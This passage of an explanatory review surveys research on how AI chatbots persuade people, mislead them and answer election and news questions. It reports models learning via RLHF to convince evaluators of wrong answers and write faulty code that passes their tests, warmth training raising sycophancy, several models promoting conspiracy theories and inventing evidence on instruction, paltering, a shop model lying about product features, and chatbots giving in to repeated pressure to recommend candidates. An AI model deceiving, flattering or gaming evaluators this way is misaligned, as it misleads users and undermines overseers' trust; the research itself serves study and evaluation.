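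Participants in the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues were poor at noticing inaccurate claims. The researchers asked them whether their partner had lied or made things up, and their answers had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of claims that were inaccurate. Participants' feeling of having learned a lot was also as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

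The trade-off does not always hold. Accuracy varied widely between the models in the 2026 experiments, and some were more accurate on average than the human persuaders.

### Voters in three countries

Opinions on policy may be easier to change than a choice between candidates. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested chatbots before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. In the US experiment, more than 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the research, report that the chatbot moved participants' preference by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale. They put the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than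 one percentage point.

Lin and colleagues also asked people how they would vote if the election were that day. The figures below compare people who talked to a chatbot supporting the candidate with people who talked to one supporting the rival, so each figure combines the support the candidate gained from the first chatbot with the support lost because of the second.

| Country | Candidate | Difference in intended votes (percentage points) |
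|---|---|---:|
| United States | Harris | 3.1 |
| United States | Trump | 2.2 |
| Canada | Carney | 8.4 |
| Canada | Poilievre | 9.8 |
| Poland | Trzaskowski | 9.5 |
| Poland | Nawrocki | 6.3 |

In Canada and Poland, Lin and colleagues instructed some chatbots to avoid facts and evidence. This is close to a direct test of information density, and the results for intended votes are mixed. Support for Pierre Poilievre rose by 7.2 points after a normal conversation, but by only 2.5 after one with a chatbot told to avoid facts. The difference was not significant for Mark Carney or either Polish candidate. The Canadian chatbots told to avoid facts were less accurate by nearly 5 points out of 100, so asking a model for fewer facts does not necessarily make it more truthful.

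Chatbots that argued for the right-leaning candidate were less accurate in all three countries, although they were told to stick to the truth. On a 100-point accuracy scale, they scored about 22 points lower in the United States, 6 in Poland and 3 in Canada. A model with web search scored the statements, and a politically balanced group of 801 Americans tended to agree with its ratings on a sample of 80. But the scores reflect one-sidedness as well as falsehood. The model gave 0 to both a passage praising Harris's transparency and one praising Trump's integrity, mainly because it rated them as biased. Much of that praise is opinion, which can't be fact-checked.

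### Rewarding answers that sound right

Researchers instructed the chatbots in these experiments to persuade. Ordinary post-training can also make a model more persuasive, even if no one intends it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge a model's outputs, a reward model learns to imitate their judgements, and further training steers the language model towards outputs that the reward model scores highly. If people approve wrong answers that read well, the training rewards good writing even when the answer is wrong.

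*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) showed that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can make a model better at convincing people that its answers are right, though the models tested were small and are now long out of date. In one task, a model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer, and evaluators had three minutes to decide whether it was right. Evaluators approved 6 to 9 percentage points more of the answers after RLHF, depending on the reward model, while the share of correct answers barely changed.

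The more informative comparison uses only questions the model got wrong both before and after training. Evaluators accepted 41 percent of those wrong answers before training and 65 percent after. With a reward model built from general chatbot preferences, the figure rose from 47 to 70 percent. The trained models had learned to select or invent supporting evidence and to build consistent arguments for false conclusions.

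A second task, writing computer programs, gave a similar result: acceptance of wrong programs rose by 18 points. Evaluators tended to check a program with two or three simple tests, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests. The model learned to write faulty programs that passed the evaluators' own tests and were harder to read. This reward is a substitute for human approval, but it matched the evaluators' verdicts almost as well as the evaluators matched each other. The time limits also matter, since someone with an hour to spend on the passage would presumably have caught more of the errors.

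Human approval can also reward sycophancy, in which the model doesn't need to persuade users because it confirms a falsehood they already believe. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, found that training a model to sound friendly can increase sycophancy even when human approval plays no part in the training. They rewrote the replies in real chatbot conversations to be warmer, tried to keep the content the same, and trained five models, including GPT-4o, on the result.

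The warm models made more mistakes than the original models on medical questions, trivia, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The increase averaged 7.4 percentage points, from original error rates of 4 to 35 percent. (The paper's abstract gives a higher range, 10 to 30 points.) The gap grew to 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief along with the question. It was also larger when the user sounded sad. In the paper's illustration, a sad user says they think the Earth is flat, and the warm model offers sympathy and agrees.

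Further training of any kind can damage a model, so as a check, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, terse style. Those models did about as well as the originals, and sometimes better. The warm models also kept their general ability, since nearly all of them scored as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. A developer who relied on those tests would have missed the problem. Ibrahim and colleagues suspect the cause lies in human writing, where people who use warm language also often avoid contradicting others, so a model that learns one habit may pick up the other.

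### Paid participants and real life

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people who were paid for their attention. Participants in the election experiments also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). Critics can object that such participants may just say what they think researchers want to hear, and that few people would have a long political argument with a chatbot in their own time.

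If participants were only being polite, the effects should vanish once the session ends. They shrink a great deal, but some of the change lasts:

| Experiment | Time since the conversation | Effect at first (points) | Effect later (points) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o conversation, 2025 | 1 month | 8.8 | 3.2 |
| GPT-4o written message, 2025 | 1 month | 6.1 | 3.0 |
| AI against human experts, 2026: AI | 5 to 10 months | 12.9 | 1.9 |
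| AI against human experts, 2026: humans | 5 to 10 months | 7.3 | 0.4 (within chance) |

After a month, the conversation had lost nearly all its advantage over the written message. In the American election experiment, Lin and colleagues estimate that about a third of the initial shift remained after more than a month, or a quarter assuming everyone who didn't return for the follow-up had gone back to their old view. Those estimates are based on people whose opinions had moved, but a direct comparison of the two groups' candidate preferences at that point could not rule out that the effect had disappeared.

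Donating money is harder to explain as politeness than saying one agrees. Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation with either an AI or a professional fundraiser. Compared with a control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the fundraisers by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. A bonus received during a study is also easier to give away than money people already had.

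The second half of the objection is stronger, and showing that effects last does not answer it. The conversations in the 2026 experiments ran for a median of 14 minutes. Participants in the 2025 experiments continued for seven exchanges on average, though they could have stopped after two without losing their fee, but they had already signed up for a study. Outside a study, as Vargiu and Nai note, people can ignore the chatbot, and they also hear from the other side. If a campaign's chatbot moves each person it talks to by 10 points but reaches only 2 voters in 100, the average shift across the electorate is 0.2 points. If only 14 percent of that shift lasts, as in the 2026 follow-up, it falls to under 0.03 points.

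The effect sizes measured in these studies are therefore a poor guide to how much a chatbot would affect an election. The ranking of the factors that increase persuasion is probably more reliable, because earlier research found that treatments that work better on paid online participants also tend to work better on representative samples.

Machine-written arguments also reach users more easily when the users start the conversation. The homeowner who asks the shop's chatbot about the Marlow 40 wants an answer, will read it closely, and has no rival chatbot arguing the other side.

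## Does the truth persuade better than a falsehood?

The political experiments can't show whether the truth has an advantage, because neither side of a policy argument is simply true. The truth might be expected to have one because true claims have more evidence behind them, fit better with whatever else the listener knows, and don't require the speaker to keep an invented story consistent. But a liar can invent stronger evidence than an honest speaker has, and listeners who can't check it may find it as convincing as real evidence.

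The first results with chatbots were encouraging. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) reports two studies with a total of 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each participant described the theory and the evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory for about eight minutes, responding to the person's own reasons, while a control group chatted with the model about a neutral topic. On a 100-point scale, belief fell 16.8 points more than in the control group in one study and 12.3 points more in the other, or about 20 percent of its starting level. Unlike the political effects, the drop had not shrunk two months later. Belief fell by about 6 points even among people who rated the theory as extremely important to their worldview.

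This experiment started a line of research on AI debunking. In *Short dialogues with AI reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues extended it to theories with deep ties to religious and ethnic identity. In other follow-up work, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *DebunkBot Uses AI to Make Belief In Conspiracy Theories Crumble*, people who felt persuaded overwhelmingly credited the model's focus on evidence. But the chatbot in the 2024 experiments argued only for the accurate side, and it might have been just as persuasive arguing for the inaccurate one.

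### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a model could argue for and against conspiracy theories. A later version of the paper has four studies with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it. The researchers kept only people who answered between 25 and 75 out of 100, so belief could rise or fall. They randomly instructed the model to argue either that the theory was true or that it was false.

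In Study 1, Costello and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards and allowed it to invent evidence. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. In Study 2, they allowed the standard GPT-4o to do the same and got similar results. They did not detect a difference in average strength between arguing for the theory and arguing against it in either study.

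These studies had no control group, so some of the change could come from thinking about the theory again. If that alone lowered belief by 2 points, for example, the changes caused by the model in Study 1 would be a 15.6-point rise and a 10.1-point fall. This effect was probably small, because belief in the 2024 control groups fell by only 1 to 3 percent.

The truth did have one advantage that doesn't show up in the averages. Very large changes of mind, such as shifts of 40 points or more, were more common when the model argued against the theory.

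### What the listener already knows

The tie may depend on choosing people who were unsure. Someone who already holds a true belief can move further towards a falsehood than towards the truth, which makes raw comparisons misleading. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) asked people to rate news headlines on a five-point scale before and after reading an explanation from GPT-3, a much older model. Deceptive explanations changed the ratings by 0.3 to 0.4 points more than honest ones. This gap may not mean that lies persuade better, because people who had already rated a headline correctly had little reason to change their rating after an honest explanation. Deceptive explanations of false headlines were also less convincing when their reasoning did not support the conclusion.

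In the main experiment of *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people earned money for correct quiz answers while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to steer them towards the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. They chose the answer it argued for about twice as often when that answer was right. Most of that gap reflects what they already knew, since people who took the quiz alone got 70.2 percent right. Truthful persuasion raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points, and deceptive persuasion lowered it by 15.1.

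By that measure deception looks slightly stronger, but it had more answers to change, because people working alone got about 70 percent of the questions right. Truthful persuasion reduced the number of wrong answers by about 41 percent, while deceptive persuasion reduced the number of right answers by about 22 percent. The same calculation gives 34 and 23 percent for a second experiment with DeepSeek v3. Truthful persuasion therefore changed a larger share of the answers it could change, perhaps because people who are right tend to have better reasons for their answers.

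In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered questions on physics, probability and similar subjects, rated their confidence, and then discussed some of the questions with GPT-4.5 or GPT-5, which argued for an assigned answer. The table shows how often the AI would persuade someone it disagreed with, as estimated by a statistical model fitted to the results.

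| Person's first answer | Model argued for | Persuaded if 50% confident | Persuaded if 90% confident |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Wrong | the truth | 83% | 77% |
| Right | a falsehood | 82% | 60% |

The truth had almost no persuasive advantage over falsehood among people who were 50 percent confident in their view, but it had an advantage of about 17 points among those who were 90 percent confident. Nearly all of this advantage came from people who were confident and correct, and so resisted the falsehood. The analysis was exploratory, but it fits the conspiracy experiments, where everyone began unsure and arguments for the truth and for the falsehood were equally persuasive.

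Some false positions are also hard to defend. One question was when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day is half as large as it will be on day 10. The answer is day 9, and when the model had to argue for day 5, it conceded in 54 percent of conversations. Across all four experiments by Jones and colleagues, models conceded in 8 percent of conversations when arguing for a falsehood and in only one of 1,467 when arguing for the truth. Without the concessions, the average truth advantage fell just short of statistical significance, though the effect of confidence remained.

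This is little reassurance for someone who asks a chatbot because they don't know the answer. The homeowner has no existing belief about the Marlow 40's temperature limit that would make them doubt a false figure, and a chatbot can defend −25 °C as easily as −10 °C.

### Telling the model to be accurate

If listeners can't filter out falsehoods, the model might be able to. In Study 3, Costello and colleagues no longer allowed the standard GPT-4o to invent evidence. They told it to persuade using only accurate and truthful arguments, an instruction called a truth constraint. Under this constraint, the model raised belief by only 4.55 points when arguing for the conspiracy theory, but still lowered belief by 10.98 points when arguing against it, about as much as before.

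The constraint made the model less effective at promoting the theory in two ways. In 14.8 percent of the conversations where it was supposed to promote the theory, the model didn't try, and often began presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. These conversations lowered belief by 14.4 points on average. In the rest, the model did promote the theory, but raised belief by only roughly 8 points, 57 percent of the effect in Study 1. Costello and colleagues attribute the overall decline largely to the conversations where the model didn't try. Judging by their figures, though, the weaker arguments in the other conversations seem to have mattered more, accounting for about 6 of the 9 points lost since Study 1.

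Study 3 used separately recruited participants, who were on average about 11 years younger than those in the first two studies. Age could explain some of the change between studies, but it can't easily explain why promotion of conspiracy theories became weaker while the debunking effect stayed the same. The comparison within Study 3 is also more reliable, because the direction the model argued was randomly assigned. When Costello and colleagues limited that comparison to conversations where the model would have followed either instruction, promotion was 3.1 points weaker than debunking, with a 95 percent interval that only just excluded zero.

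A truth constraint in a prompt protects users only if whoever writes the prompt wants it there. A shop that wants to sell unsuitable heat pumps can leave it out.

### Misleading with accurate claims

Even with the constraint, the model increased belief in conspiracy theories, and it seems to have done so mainly by paltering, for example by stressing suggestive facts and leaving out their context. It clearly didn't need many false claims, because belief still rose in the quarter of promoting conversations with the most accurate claims, by 10.7 points in Study 1, 11.5 in Study 2 and 5.1 in Study 3. However, each figure comes from only about 100 conversations, and a high average accuracy score doesn't rule out an occasional false claim.

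As in the political experiments, an AI system with web access scored each claim separately, so a misleading selection of true claims could still score well.

People also have trouble identifying paltering. When two researchers on Jones and colleagues' team classified sample conversations, their agreement on which statements were technically true but misleading was 0.36, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their median agreement on the other categories was 0.62. The persuaders in those experiments were allowed to lie, and only 51 of 3,563 conversations contained misleading statements but no false ones. Paltering may become more common when persuaders are forbidden to lie but still rewarded for persuading.

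Paltering can also appear when nobody asks for it. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from GPT-4o-mini, which described an investment fund as having historically shown strong returns but omitted its high risks. Liang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning from human feedback made paltering more frequent and more harmful in the small models they tested, and also increased outright falsehoods. In a simulated shop, one model had information that a product lacked the feature a customer wanted, but claimed the feature was there in 12 percent of cases before training for customer satisfaction and in 68 percent after. They used an AI judge to label paltering and other evasive language. The judge usually matched the majority view of human raters, but the raters agreed with one another only slightly.

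The harm done by accurate but misleading text also depends on how many people see it. Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* describes research by Duncan Watts, David Rand and Jennifer Allen that compared Facebook posts fact-checkers had flagged as false with unflagged posts that raised doubts about COVID-19 vaccines, such as an accurate report of a healthy person who died after vaccination. A flagged post discouraged vaccination more per view, but far more people saw the unflagged ones. CIDRAP's *Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance* reports that unflagged posts lowered the intention to get vaccinated by an estimated 2.28 percentage points per user, and flagged posts by 0.05. The unflagged posts were ordinary news stories and posts, and some of their writers may not have meant to mislead, so not all of them count as paltering. Still, a filter that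 removed every false claim would have left almost all of this effect.

### Four newer models

Study 4 tested four models that were among the most advanced at the time, with each company's normal safeguards in place. The prompts again allowed the models to invent evidence. The table shows what happened when the researchers told each model to promote the conspiracy theory.

| Model | Change in belief (points) | Tried to promote the theory | False claims |
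|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 97% | 41% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 94% | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 88% | 89% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 21% | 4% |

GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in 62.5 percent of these conversations and refused outright in another 15.6 percent. The other three models promoted conspiracy theories as readily as they debunked them. When told to debunk a theory, they lowered belief by 17.1 points (Claude), 18.5 (Grok) and 25.3 (Gemini). Debunking had a larger effect than promotion in only one of the three.

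Claude, the most persuasive promoter, made false claims at about half the rate of Grok or Gemini. The models differ in too many other ways for this to show that lying doesn't help, but it fits an earlier finding by Hackenburg and colleagues that telling a model to fabricate information did not make it more persuasive.

GPT-5.2 shows that a developer can build a capable model that mostly won't argue for a conspiracy theory, even when the prompt allows it to lie. Ordinary safeguards did not guarantee this in the other three models. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all released newer models since, so the ranking of companies may have changed.

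### Corrections and sharing

For ethical reasons, everyone a model had tried to convince of a conspiracy theory was corrected immediately afterwards. They read a notice that the AI might have used false information, then talked with a new instance of GPT-4o that had the full transcript and the first model's instructions. It rebutted the false claims one by one. On average, participants then believed the conspiracy theory less than they had at the start of the experiment.

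In Study 4, people who had just heard the case against the theory also had a corrective conversation, and their belief stayed low. This means the corrective conversation did not simply reverse the effect of the first one. But the conditions for a correction were close to ideal. Outside an experiment, someone who has been misled rarely learns of it within minutes, and the person correcting them rarely has a record of every false claim. The studies did not test whether a correction a week later would work as well.

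Study 4 also asked participants to write a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and to say how likely they would be to share it. The truth had a clear advantage on this measure. After debunking, the proportion who would share a post supporting the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the proportion who would share one opposing it rose by 22.2 points. After promotion, the proportion who would share a supporting post rose by only 8.8 points with Claude and 8.5 with Grok, both just short of statistical significance. It showed no detectable change with Gemini, and fell by 20.8 points with GPT-5.2, which mostly argued against the theory instead.

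In conversations where the models followed their instructions, debunking a theory changed people's willingness to share it about three times as much as promoting it did. One explanation is that spreading a false story can damage a person's reputation, so people are more careful about what they post than about what they believe. Debunking made people less willing to share the theory even when it had not lowered their belief in it.

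Nobody published the posts, and five AI models judged which side each one took. Costello and colleagues cite other research in which people's stated willingness to share predicted fairly well what they shared. Even so, less sharing wouldn't undo all the harm of a false belief, since someone convinced that a vaccine is dangerous can avoid it without posting about it.

### Trust after being misled

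In Studies 1 and 2, participants' trust in generative AI increased more after the model promoted a conspiracy theory than after it debunked one. Participants also rated the promoting model's arguments as stronger and the model itself as more informative and more collaborative. They gave these ratings before the correction, so they did not yet know that the model might have lied to them.

Another passage in the same paper appears to report the opposite. It pools conversations in which the model followed its instructions, across all four studies, and reports higher ratings after debunking, by 0.23 standard deviations for the model's arguments and manner and 0.09 for trust. Adding the later studies might have reversed the pattern, or one of the two passages might have the direction wrong. Until this is resolved, the safest reading is that people's trust right after a conversation is a poor guide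 to whether the model told them the truth.

People who trusted AI more were also easier to persuade in either direction. The gap between belief in a theory when a model argued for it and when a model argued against it was 5.4 points wider for each standard deviation of extra trust. Frequent users of AI were harder to persuade, and the gap was 4.2 points narrower for each standard deviation of extra use. Political views, religiosity and age made no reliable difference.

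## How often do chatbots give false answers in practice?

In the persuasion experiments, researchers told each chatbot which side to argue. People more often use chatbots to look things up, and several groups have tested how often the answers are false when nobody has told the model to mislead. Most of the products they tested can search the web, unlike the models in the memory benchmarks. Their published failure rates range from 0 to 90 percent.

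### Voting questions before the 2026 US midterms

Four groups tested chatbots on elections in 2026. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026) reported the largest test in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. The firm Dewey Digital took questions word for word from Google's top search suggestions, asked them about 63 close races, and collected 151,872 answers from seven products. In an October sample, 13.9 percent of answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated on a stated fact. In 5.9 percent, the error could have made someone miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. Claude's answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten.

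Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises the companies' replies when NPR put the findings to them. Anthropic, which makes Claude, pointed out that part of the research used an API, which lets developers build a model into their own software, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit responded that it had compared Claude's API and website answers internally and found them similar. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers.

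In a different test, NPR posed as three New York voters and asked five chatbots whom to vote for. All five declined at first. After two or three messages, often including a claim to be in a hurry, every chatbot except Gemini gave lists of candidates to the liberal and the conservative voter. OpenAI objected that an experiment meant to elicit a particular response does not represent how most voters use ChatGPT. Anthropic said that in one September week, about 0.01 percent of US Claude conversations contained a request for whom or what to vote for. Meta cited its spending on safety, and SpaceX, which runs Grok, did not reply.

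The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies online disinformation, used a stricter standard. Its researchers asked six models 15 ordinary questions about voting in each of ten states (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026, *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*). They first wrote complete answers from official sources, and seven analysts graded the replies against those answers. In English, 12 percent of replies were outdated or inaccurate, and another 16 percent got the main point right but left out something a voter could need. Meta's Muse Spark twice gave the wrong date for Election Day. The share of replies that were both accurate and complete was 71 percent in English and 55 percent in Spanish.

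GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete English replies 89 percent of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash 84 percent, while the other four models scored between 61 and 66 percent. Each model answered only 150 English questions of this kind, once each, so the differences among those four could easily be chance. The gap between them and the top two is too large for that. (The researchers had to test Muse Spark by hand, so its results are not strictly comparable.)

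States United's *AI and Elections*, a study of ChatGPT and Google's AI search, reports the lowest error rate. In autumn 2025, 8.2 percent of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9 percent of Google's contained a verifiable factual error. In a second round in early 2026, neither product made any. But ChatGPT left declared candidates out of 88.9 percent of its answers about who was running for governor, and Google had begun replacing its written summaries with lists of links, which leave little room for factual errors.

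At the other extreme, Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a study of four chatbots by the company Forum AI. Nearly 36 percent of their answers about elections contained a factual error, and 90 percent failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources.

| Test | What counted as a failure | Share of answers |
|---|---|---:|
| States United, second round | A verifiable factual error | 0% |
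| Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner | An error that could mislead a voter | 5.9% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues, English | Outdated or inaccurate information | 12% |
| Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner | A wrong or outdated stated fact | 13.9% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues, English | The above, or a missing detail | 29% |
| Forum AI | At least one factual error | about 36% |
| Forum AI | A fault in accuracy, bias or sources | 90% |

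If a chatbot gives the right registration deadline but omits a document the voter must bring, States United would find no factual error, while the Institute for Strategic Dialogue would mark the answer incomplete. The choice of states explains some of the remaining variation. The institute picked several because their rules had recently changed or were in dispute, so its rates probably overstate the problem nationwide.

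### Questions about the news

The best-known figure on news answers comes from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, which found at least one significant issue in 45 percent of answers. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity on accuracy, sourcing, context, and whether they separated opinion from fact.

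The 45 percent figure includes answers with a significant issue of any kind, not just false answers. Sourcing was the most common problem, affecting 31 percent of answers overall and 72 percent of Gemini's, according to the EBU and BBC. About a fifth of all answers had major accuracy problems, such as invented or outdated information. There were signs of improvement. According to ASIS International, 51 percent of answers to questions about BBC news had significant issues in the BBC's first study, compared with 37 percent in the later one.

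A test from February 2026 looks much more favourable. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,100 multiple-choice questions in six languages, based on BBC stories published the same day, and used software to score the answers. Gemini 3 Flash got 95.6 percent right, GPT-5 85 percent and the older GPT-4o mini 69 percent. In a one-day check without answer options, accuracy fell by 16 to 17 percentage points on average.

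Over 70 percent of the errors came from search, when a chatbot found nothing useful or relied on a related page with different facts. For example, a BBC Hindi story said Indians make up 7 percent of the world's merchant seafarers, but a chatbot found an English-language industry site that gave 10 to 12 percent, and answered 10. Accuracy averaged 79 percent in Hindi, compared with 89 to 91 percent in the other languages.

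Over four days, researchers in the same study also changed one detail in each question drawn from the US and Canada service so that it assumed something false, as a question from someone with an imperfect memory might. Four leading models that had scored between 88 and 96 percent on the original questions scored between 19 and 70 percent on the altered ones. The worst model accepted the invented fact 64 percent of the time.

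Chatbots sometimes spotted the false premise in a question and still answered incorrectly. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary by two of the researchers, reports that Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80 percent of the false premises but answered only 55 percent of the questions correctly. Grok 4 flagged 59 percent but answered 70 percent correctly, because its search often found the facts anyway.

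### Falsehoods already in circulation

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tests chatbots only on claims it has already established to be false. Euronews (2025) describes how it put ten such claims to each chatbot in three ways: a neutral question, a leading question that assumed the claim was true, and a malicious prompt written to get around the chatbot's safeguards. According to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), ten leading chatbots repeated the claims 18 percent of the time in August 2024 and 35 percent a year later. The full breakdown is less bleak than the title:

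| Response | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Gave no answer | 31% | 0% |
| Debunked the claim (remainder) | 51% | 65% |

Chatbots repeated more falsehoods and also debunked more of them, because they had stopped declining to answer. Among the questions they did answer, the share of false replies rose from 26 to 35 percent, a real deterioration but well short of a doubling. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) attributes the change to updates that gave chatbots web access, made them decline less often, and made them more useful for some questions. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) puts the rate at just over 28 percent across 11 chatbots by January 2026. Each chatbot is tested on ten claims with three prompts per claim, so a single answer changes its score by more than three points.

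In August 2026, NPR and NewsGuard found that chatbots mostly debunked foreign propaganda and did better than search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. Lin and Blachez (2026) report in *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* that 11 chatbots repeated pro-China falsehoods 24 percent of the time when asked in English and 33 percent when asked in Mandarin. Seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk such claims 53 percent of the time, according to Mediaweek's *Study* (2026).

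Unreliable AI search summaries are a concern because people see them without choosing to open a chatbot. States United notes that 60 percent of US adults say they read these summaries. It also cites a study for *The New York Times*, which found that Google's summaries linked to sources that did not support their claims at rates of 37 to 56 percent, depending on the model. An unsupported answer can still be true, so these rates do not measure how often the summaries were false.

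Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tested chatbots in a way closer to how a curious reader might use them. From February 2026, its reporters asked ChatGPT, Grok and several versions of Gemini a neutrally worded question about each claim just before publishing their fact-check of it. In five months they recorded 39 major errors, many about pictures and video. Most of the models accepted an AI-generated picture of a broken Ryanair cabin window as real. Full Fact doesn't report how many questions it asked, so the error rate is unknown.

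Its reporters also repeated their questions after publishing the fact-checks. Every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture then corrected its answer. On other questions, some models repeated their errors. Grok withdrew a quotation it had misattributed to Zohran Mamdani, but then wrongly denied that he was mayor of New York.

OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used the API and had given the models links to social media posts instead of the images. Using links could have affected the results, since a model may be unable to see a picture behind a link, but users paste links too. Google said the Gemini models were out of date, and that its website consistently debunked the same claims in a retest. But Google ran the retest after Full Fact had contacted it, when Gemini could already find many of the fact-checks online, so the retest doesn't show how Gemini would have answered on the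 day a fake picture first spread. X did not respond.

### Why the rates can't be compared directly

Suppose a chatbot gets 5 percent of well-formed questions wrong, and 50 percent of questions that assume something false. If 2 in every 100 everyday questions contain a false assumption, it will be wrong 5.9 percent of the time in ordinary use. If 20 in every 100 do, it will be wrong 14 percent of the time. The same chatbot would be wrong 50 percent of the time on an adversarial test made up entirely of such questions. None of the tests above measured how often everyday questions contain a false assumption.

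Adversarial tests are still useful because they show how a chatbot responds to someone who has just seen a false story or who wants help spreading one. NewsGuard's overall rate gives equal weight to these two kinds of user and a third who asks a neutral question.

Drawing questions at random from a body of facts avoids choosing them for their difficulty, but it gives every fact the same weight, even though far more people need to know the date of an election than the nationality of merchant seafarers. To estimate the everyday error rate, researchers would need a random sample of real conversations and someone to check the answers. Innovating for the Public Good used search suggestions, which are closer to the wording of real conversations, but its questions covered only close races, and the researchers, not voters, decided how often to ask each one.

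The ranking of products can change with the type of question. ChatGPT's models did well in both 2026 tests of voting procedure that compared several companies' products. But GPT-5 came last among the leading models on same-day news, and it scored lowest of the four on questions with a false premise. Gemini 3.5 Flash came second on ordinary voting questions, but it gave ambiguous replies 18 percent of the time when the Institute for Strategic Dialogue asked leading questions about election fraud and similar controversies. No model affirmed the false claims in those leading questions more than 4 percent of the time.

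The companies' complaint about APIs is also partly valid. An API can lack the consumer product's system prompt and safeguards, as de la Fuente and colleagues acknowledge. But that difference doesn't explain all the errors, since Muse Spark answered through Meta's own chatbot and had the lowest accuracy in that study. None of these rates is much help to the homeowner asking a shop about a heat pump, because the shop chooses its own model, instructions and documents.

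### Does machine-written disinformation reach people?

Making disinformation with a chatbot is easy. The German newsroom CORRECTIV asked four chatbots to turn eight false claims into fake news posts in the style of real broadcasters. Three did so, Notebookcheck reports, and ChatGPT produced most of its fakes immediately. Only Copilot added a visible AI label.

Measuring how much of this material circulates is harder. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the pro-Kremlin Pravda network published more than 3.6 million articles in a year. That total does not separate model-written text from text that people wrote or software copied. Suzgun and colleagues cite an audit of 1,500 American newspapers in which about 9 percent of new articles were at least partly AI-generated, but these articles are not necessarily false.

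One argument that fears are overstated is that the internet already held more false stories than anyone had time to read, so another fake article adds little unless someone sees it. The Facebook research on vaccines supports this, since posts flagged as false did little harm overall because few people saw them. Shortly before the 2024 US election, the Atlantic Council (2024) also observed that few deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video, had had the impact observers feared. People treated most of them more like memes than evidence.

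Chatbots weaken the argument that propaganda is limited by attention, because a propagandist no longer has to attract readers. According to Axios, the Pravda network aims mainly to influence what chatbots write. NewsGuard found in early 2025 that ten major chatbots repeated the network's claims a third of the time. If a chatbot finds one of the network's articles while searching, it can pass the claim on to a user who has never heard of the site and is already paying attention. Bot Mutiny cites an NPR report that campaigns and influence operations now write material to influence chatbots' answers. The 2024 experience is also less reassuring now that about half of US adults use chatbots, up from a third that year.

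None of these tests measured whether a false answer changed users' beliefs. The persuasion experiments show that it could, at least for people who read a chatbot's arguments closely. But they don't show how many users encounter a planted claim, and neither do NewsGuard's tests, because its testers bring up the false claims themselves. Current evidence for a large supply of disinformation is much stronger than the evidence for a large effect on beliefs.

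The risk probably varies by topic. Earlier research by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that propagandists can influence chatbots by targeting "data voids", subjects on which authoritative information is sparse. For example, there may be only one official page, or none, to counter a false claim about a county's ballot drop boxes, whereas thousands of news reports and fact-checks are available to counter one about a presidential election.

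## How do people come to trust an AI system?

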